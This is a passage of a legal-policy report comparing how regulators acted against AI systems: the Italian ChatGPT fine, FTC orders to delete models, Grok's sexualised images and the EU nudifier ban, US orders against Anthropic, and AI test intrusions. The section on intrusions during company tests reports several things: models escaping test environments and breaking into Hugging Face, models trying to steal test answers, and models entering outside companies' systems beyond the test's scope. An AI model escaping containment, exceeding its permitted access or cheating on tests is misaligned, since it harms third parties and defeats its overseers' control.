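A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections. According to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, the Garante had lost jurisdiction when OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. PPC Land (2026) stresses that the court did not find OpenAI innocent.

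The same rule had allowed the Garante to act alone in 2023, because OpenAI had no EU establishment then. If the Garante had finished its investigation before OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary, the fine might have survived this objection. OpenAI had already changed ChatGPT in response to the emergency order, and the court's ruling did not reverse those changes.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the annulled decision the only final one of its kind in Europe. (That is a little too strong, because the Garante also fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025.)

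### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than the Garante by requiring companies to destroy models. It enforces a 1914 law that now forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it holds that companies should not keep models built on wrongly obtained data.

Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo-storage app called Ever. It told users that it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on. But until April 2019, the feature was on by default for most users, and they could not turn it off. Everalbum used faces from users' photos to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to businesses. It also kept photos that it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts.

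NBC News reported on the practice in May 2019. The FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum about twenty months later, in January 2021. It required the company to delete photos from closed accounts, the face data it had extracted without consent, and every model it had developed with users' photos or videos.

The order eliminated the old models, but the company, by then called Paravision, kept selling face recognition. It had closed the Ever app in 2020 and said its latest model used no Ever data.

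In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built on data from children who had used its diet app without proper parental consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a face-recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Under a 2023 settlement, the company had to delete the system's images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. It also agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years.

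Deleting a model avoids the main difficulty with unlearning, which is proving that the removed data no longer affects the model. Deletion is also one of the few ways to take away what a company gained, since the FTC usually cannot fine a first offender under the FTC Act of 1914.

But the companies agreed to these orders, so it is uncertain what a court would let the FTC impose on a company that contested one. The models were also fairly specialised. Deleting a large language model because of a small part of its training data would destroy far more, including the work of every business that had built on it, and a court might well find such an order disproportionate.

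### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. X had just made editing a posted picture much easier. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised ones in eleven days. About 23,000 appeared to show children. (The total includes pictures of people in swimwear, and the group did not check who had consented.)

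Authorities reacted within about two weeks. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the next day. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services.

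X first limited image generation on its network to paying users. On 14 January, it said it had stopped Grok on X from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok within about three weeks.

When nine journalists tested Grok after these changes, it still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests, although they had often said that the person did not consent. In March a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop making such images of people in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. None of these measures could retrieve images that people had already saved or shared.

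Existing law worked against X mainly because the Digital Services Act imposes risk duties on very large platforms. Those duties do not cover a small "nudifier" app with its own website, and criminal law generally punishes the person who makes or shares an image. Lawmakers therefore added a ban on the tools themselves to the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### How the ban treats old systems

The ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person without their consent, and all child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the Grok images began to spread. Soares reported that the Parliament's lead negotiator hoped the ban would start in July, while the Council proposed about February 2027, which Caroli said would leave "almost one year of harm".

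A provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose purpose is to make such material. A provider also breaks it by offering a system without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that people observe or report. A general image generator with good filters is therefore legal even if someone occasionally defeats them.

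Like the Act's other prohibitions, this one has no exemption for existing systems, so a nudifier app from 2024 gets no more time to comply than one from 2027. The wording leaves a little room to argue otherwise, because the ban on providers refers to "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and the maker of the 2024 app did both before the ban applied. The Commission has already rejected that reading for the earlier prohibitions. The duty to correct reported misuse would also make little sense if it ended at release.

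Critics of the draft said it was unclear how effective a safeguard had to be. Researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe added that checking whether the person in a picture had consented could create privacy risks of its own. The final recitals partly address the first complaint by defining adequate measures as those that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, though companies still have to work out what counts as sufficient.

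### Open releases under the ban

The ban has no exemption for open-source systems, but their providers have lighter duties after release under recital 12. When people bypass the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, given how it was released. The recital gives open-source releases as an example, and for those a safer new version may be all a developer can offer.

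Compliance therefore depends mostly on what the developer does before release. The recital's list of safeguards includes cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, and the effects of both remain in any copy of the weights. It also lists filters, which a user can delete. The regulation does not settle whether deleting a filter counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does not, an open image generator that relies on a filter could break the ban.

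The ban applies to AI *systems*, and the AI Act's original recitals say that a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. A developer that uploads only a file of weights could argue that it has not supplied a system, although an app built on that file would be one.

Suppose someone altered an open image model in 2023 to make nude pictures of real people, uploaded it and then lost interest. A hosting site can remove the page, and a company that offers the model through an app must stop. But the ban largely does not cover a person who runs a saved copy at home for private purposes, because the Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. Criminal law is the remaining option, and a 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making such images and then sharing them publicly, but they have until June 2027 to do it.

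The ban does not exempt older AI systems, but it cannot be enforced against every old copy. The AI Office supervises hosted services like Grok. If a national authority asks it to act, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. By comparison, Indonesia took about two weeks to block Grok.

### Two orders against Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump announced that every US federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but agencies such as the Defense Department, which used it in many places, had six months to phase it out. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and no regulator had found a fault in the model.

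The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, and Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the label and a presidential order, finding that the government had probably punished the company illegally for its public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

Because the courts are divided, the case is poor evidence of how long removal takes. The six months are still informative because the president who set that period wanted the models removed immediately. According to press reports, the military used Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after the announcement. A government can stop buying a service within hours, but replacing it inside other software takes much longer.

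The second order worked faster because it went to the company that ran the models. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the government feared that foreign intelligence services would use the models and that the models could help in cyberattacks. Fable 5 had been public for three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

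Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, saying that a complete shutdown was the way to be sure of complying with the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the order as covering foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", and most online services do not know their customers' nationality. American users therefore lost access to models that the government had not forbidden them to use.

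The government used export controls, which long predate large language models, and it did not publish the order. In a statement carried by Newsday, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process, but that this order had not met that standard. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models before release.

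Anthropic released newer versions of both models in November. If it had published the weights of Fable 5 on launch day, foreign users could easily have downloaded them within three days.

### Intrusions during company tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then tried to steal the answers to their test.

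Anthropic then reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and later disclosed a fourth case. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, partly by guessing login details it took to be within the test's scope.

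Unlike the Italian and Grok cases, these did not start with a customer using a product. They are relevant because the EU's safety duties for the most advanced models already applied.

The Commission first used its new powers in August, asking leading developers for information about security, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily handed over documents about the intrusions. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

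On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its questions, which included whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU.

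There may also be a gap in reporting, because a duty to report incidents works only if the company complies or someone else notices. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about a May incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

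### Does the Act cover a test?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model similarly excepts research and prototyping, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reads this as excluding models used solely for those purposes before release. A company could therefore argue that an unreleased model was not yet subject to the Act, even if it broke into other systems during a test.

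The Commission takes a much wider view. It told Soares that the duty to reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. A company would therefore have to manage a model's risks during testing if the model later goes on sale. The purpose of the duty supports this view, since a risk assessment completed only at release would come too late for a model that can escape beforehand. But if a model causes damage and never goes on sale, it is hard to see when the provider's duties would have begun.

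*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act can cover even models that a company never releases publicly. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, is less certain. Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around a product reaching the market, and that using its powers against unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather reliable data on a system's performance. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to test inside a simulation, but the simulation failed. A court could find that an accident does not turn a simulated test into a real-world one, even if the model attacked a real company, although a company would then be better off legally for having contained its model badly.

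The exemption for work before release would no longer protect Sol if the model was already on the EU market at the time of the test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident had to be reported but that future ones might not. Whether the victim's regulator hears about a break-in may depend on which model a company happens to be testing.

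OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after the duties for new models had begun but before the Commission could impose fines, so OpenAI could argue that it should not be fined for the break-in. The Commission could avoid this problem by focusing on any weakness in OpenAI's risk assessment that continued after August.

Even a successful case might not change much. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and now uses another. Pandit would rather regulators specified measures for future tests, such as limits on internet access until the safety problems are solved. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but that the AI Office lacks political backing, money and technical staff.

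### Old powers and the companies that carried them out

The table leaves out the order to federal agencies, which was a dispute between a supplier and a customer.

| Case | Legal basis | Time to first action | What changed | What persisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | GDPR, 2016 | 10 days after the breach | Privacy notices, age question, right to object | The trained model |
| Everalbum | FTC Act, 1914 | About 20 months after press reports | Company had to delete its models | The business, with a new model |
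| Grok | Mainly platform laws of 2022 and 2023 | About 2 weeks | Limits on editing real people | Existing images; some misuse |
| Nudifier ban | New ban in the AI Act, 2026 | About 11 months after the Grok images | Providers need safeguards | Private copies |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | 3 days after Fable 5's launch | Both models went offline | Anthropic's other models |
| Test intrusions | AI Act, 2024 | Weeks for general questions, about 3 months for specific ones | No EU order yet | Doubt about the Act's reach |

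The older laws worked where the AI did something they already covered, such as misusing personal data or deceiving customers, regardless of when the system came out. This suggests that delaying an AI law does not leave AI systems completely unregulated, since a regulator with a general duty to enforce can do a good deal in the meantime.

But these laws addressed only part of each problem. The Garante could demand a better privacy notice much more easily than it could demand a model trained on different data. Export controls could block foreigners' access to Fable 5 but set no safety standard for it. It took a new law to make safeguards against nudification a condition of selling an image generator in the EU, and another to require risk assessments of the most advanced models.

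In every case where a deployed system changed, its operator made the change. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, X restricted Grok, and Anthropic turned its models off. The authorities gave them a reason to act, and usually threatened them. Indonesia and Malaysia could block access to Grok without X's help, but blocking does not alter a model, and Italy's experience suggests that determined users can get around it. None of these authorities recovered weights that the public had already downloaded.

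The fastest actions also received the least scrutiny beforehand. The Garante acted under emergency powers, and the Commerce Department did not publish its reasons. Acting quickly prevents harm if the authority is right, but a mistake can shut down a useful service. Courts later annulled the Italian fine and blocked the order to federal agencies, both for reasons unrelated to whether the AI was dangerous.

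These well-known cases are not a representative sample. Most involve large companies with offices, lawyers and reputations, which are the easiest to find and the most likely to obey. Obscure operators get less attention, but in August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of sixteen nudifier websites under existing state and federal law. About ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California by mid-2025, though a site that closes can reopen under another name. A list like this also leaves out complaints that an authority never pursued because it could not identify anyone to sue.

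Future records should be a little better because the Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on the systems it supervises, including company names and any penalties. The Office must also issue a formal decision when it closes an unsuccessful case, so the published record should include some of these cases, but not complaints it never took up.
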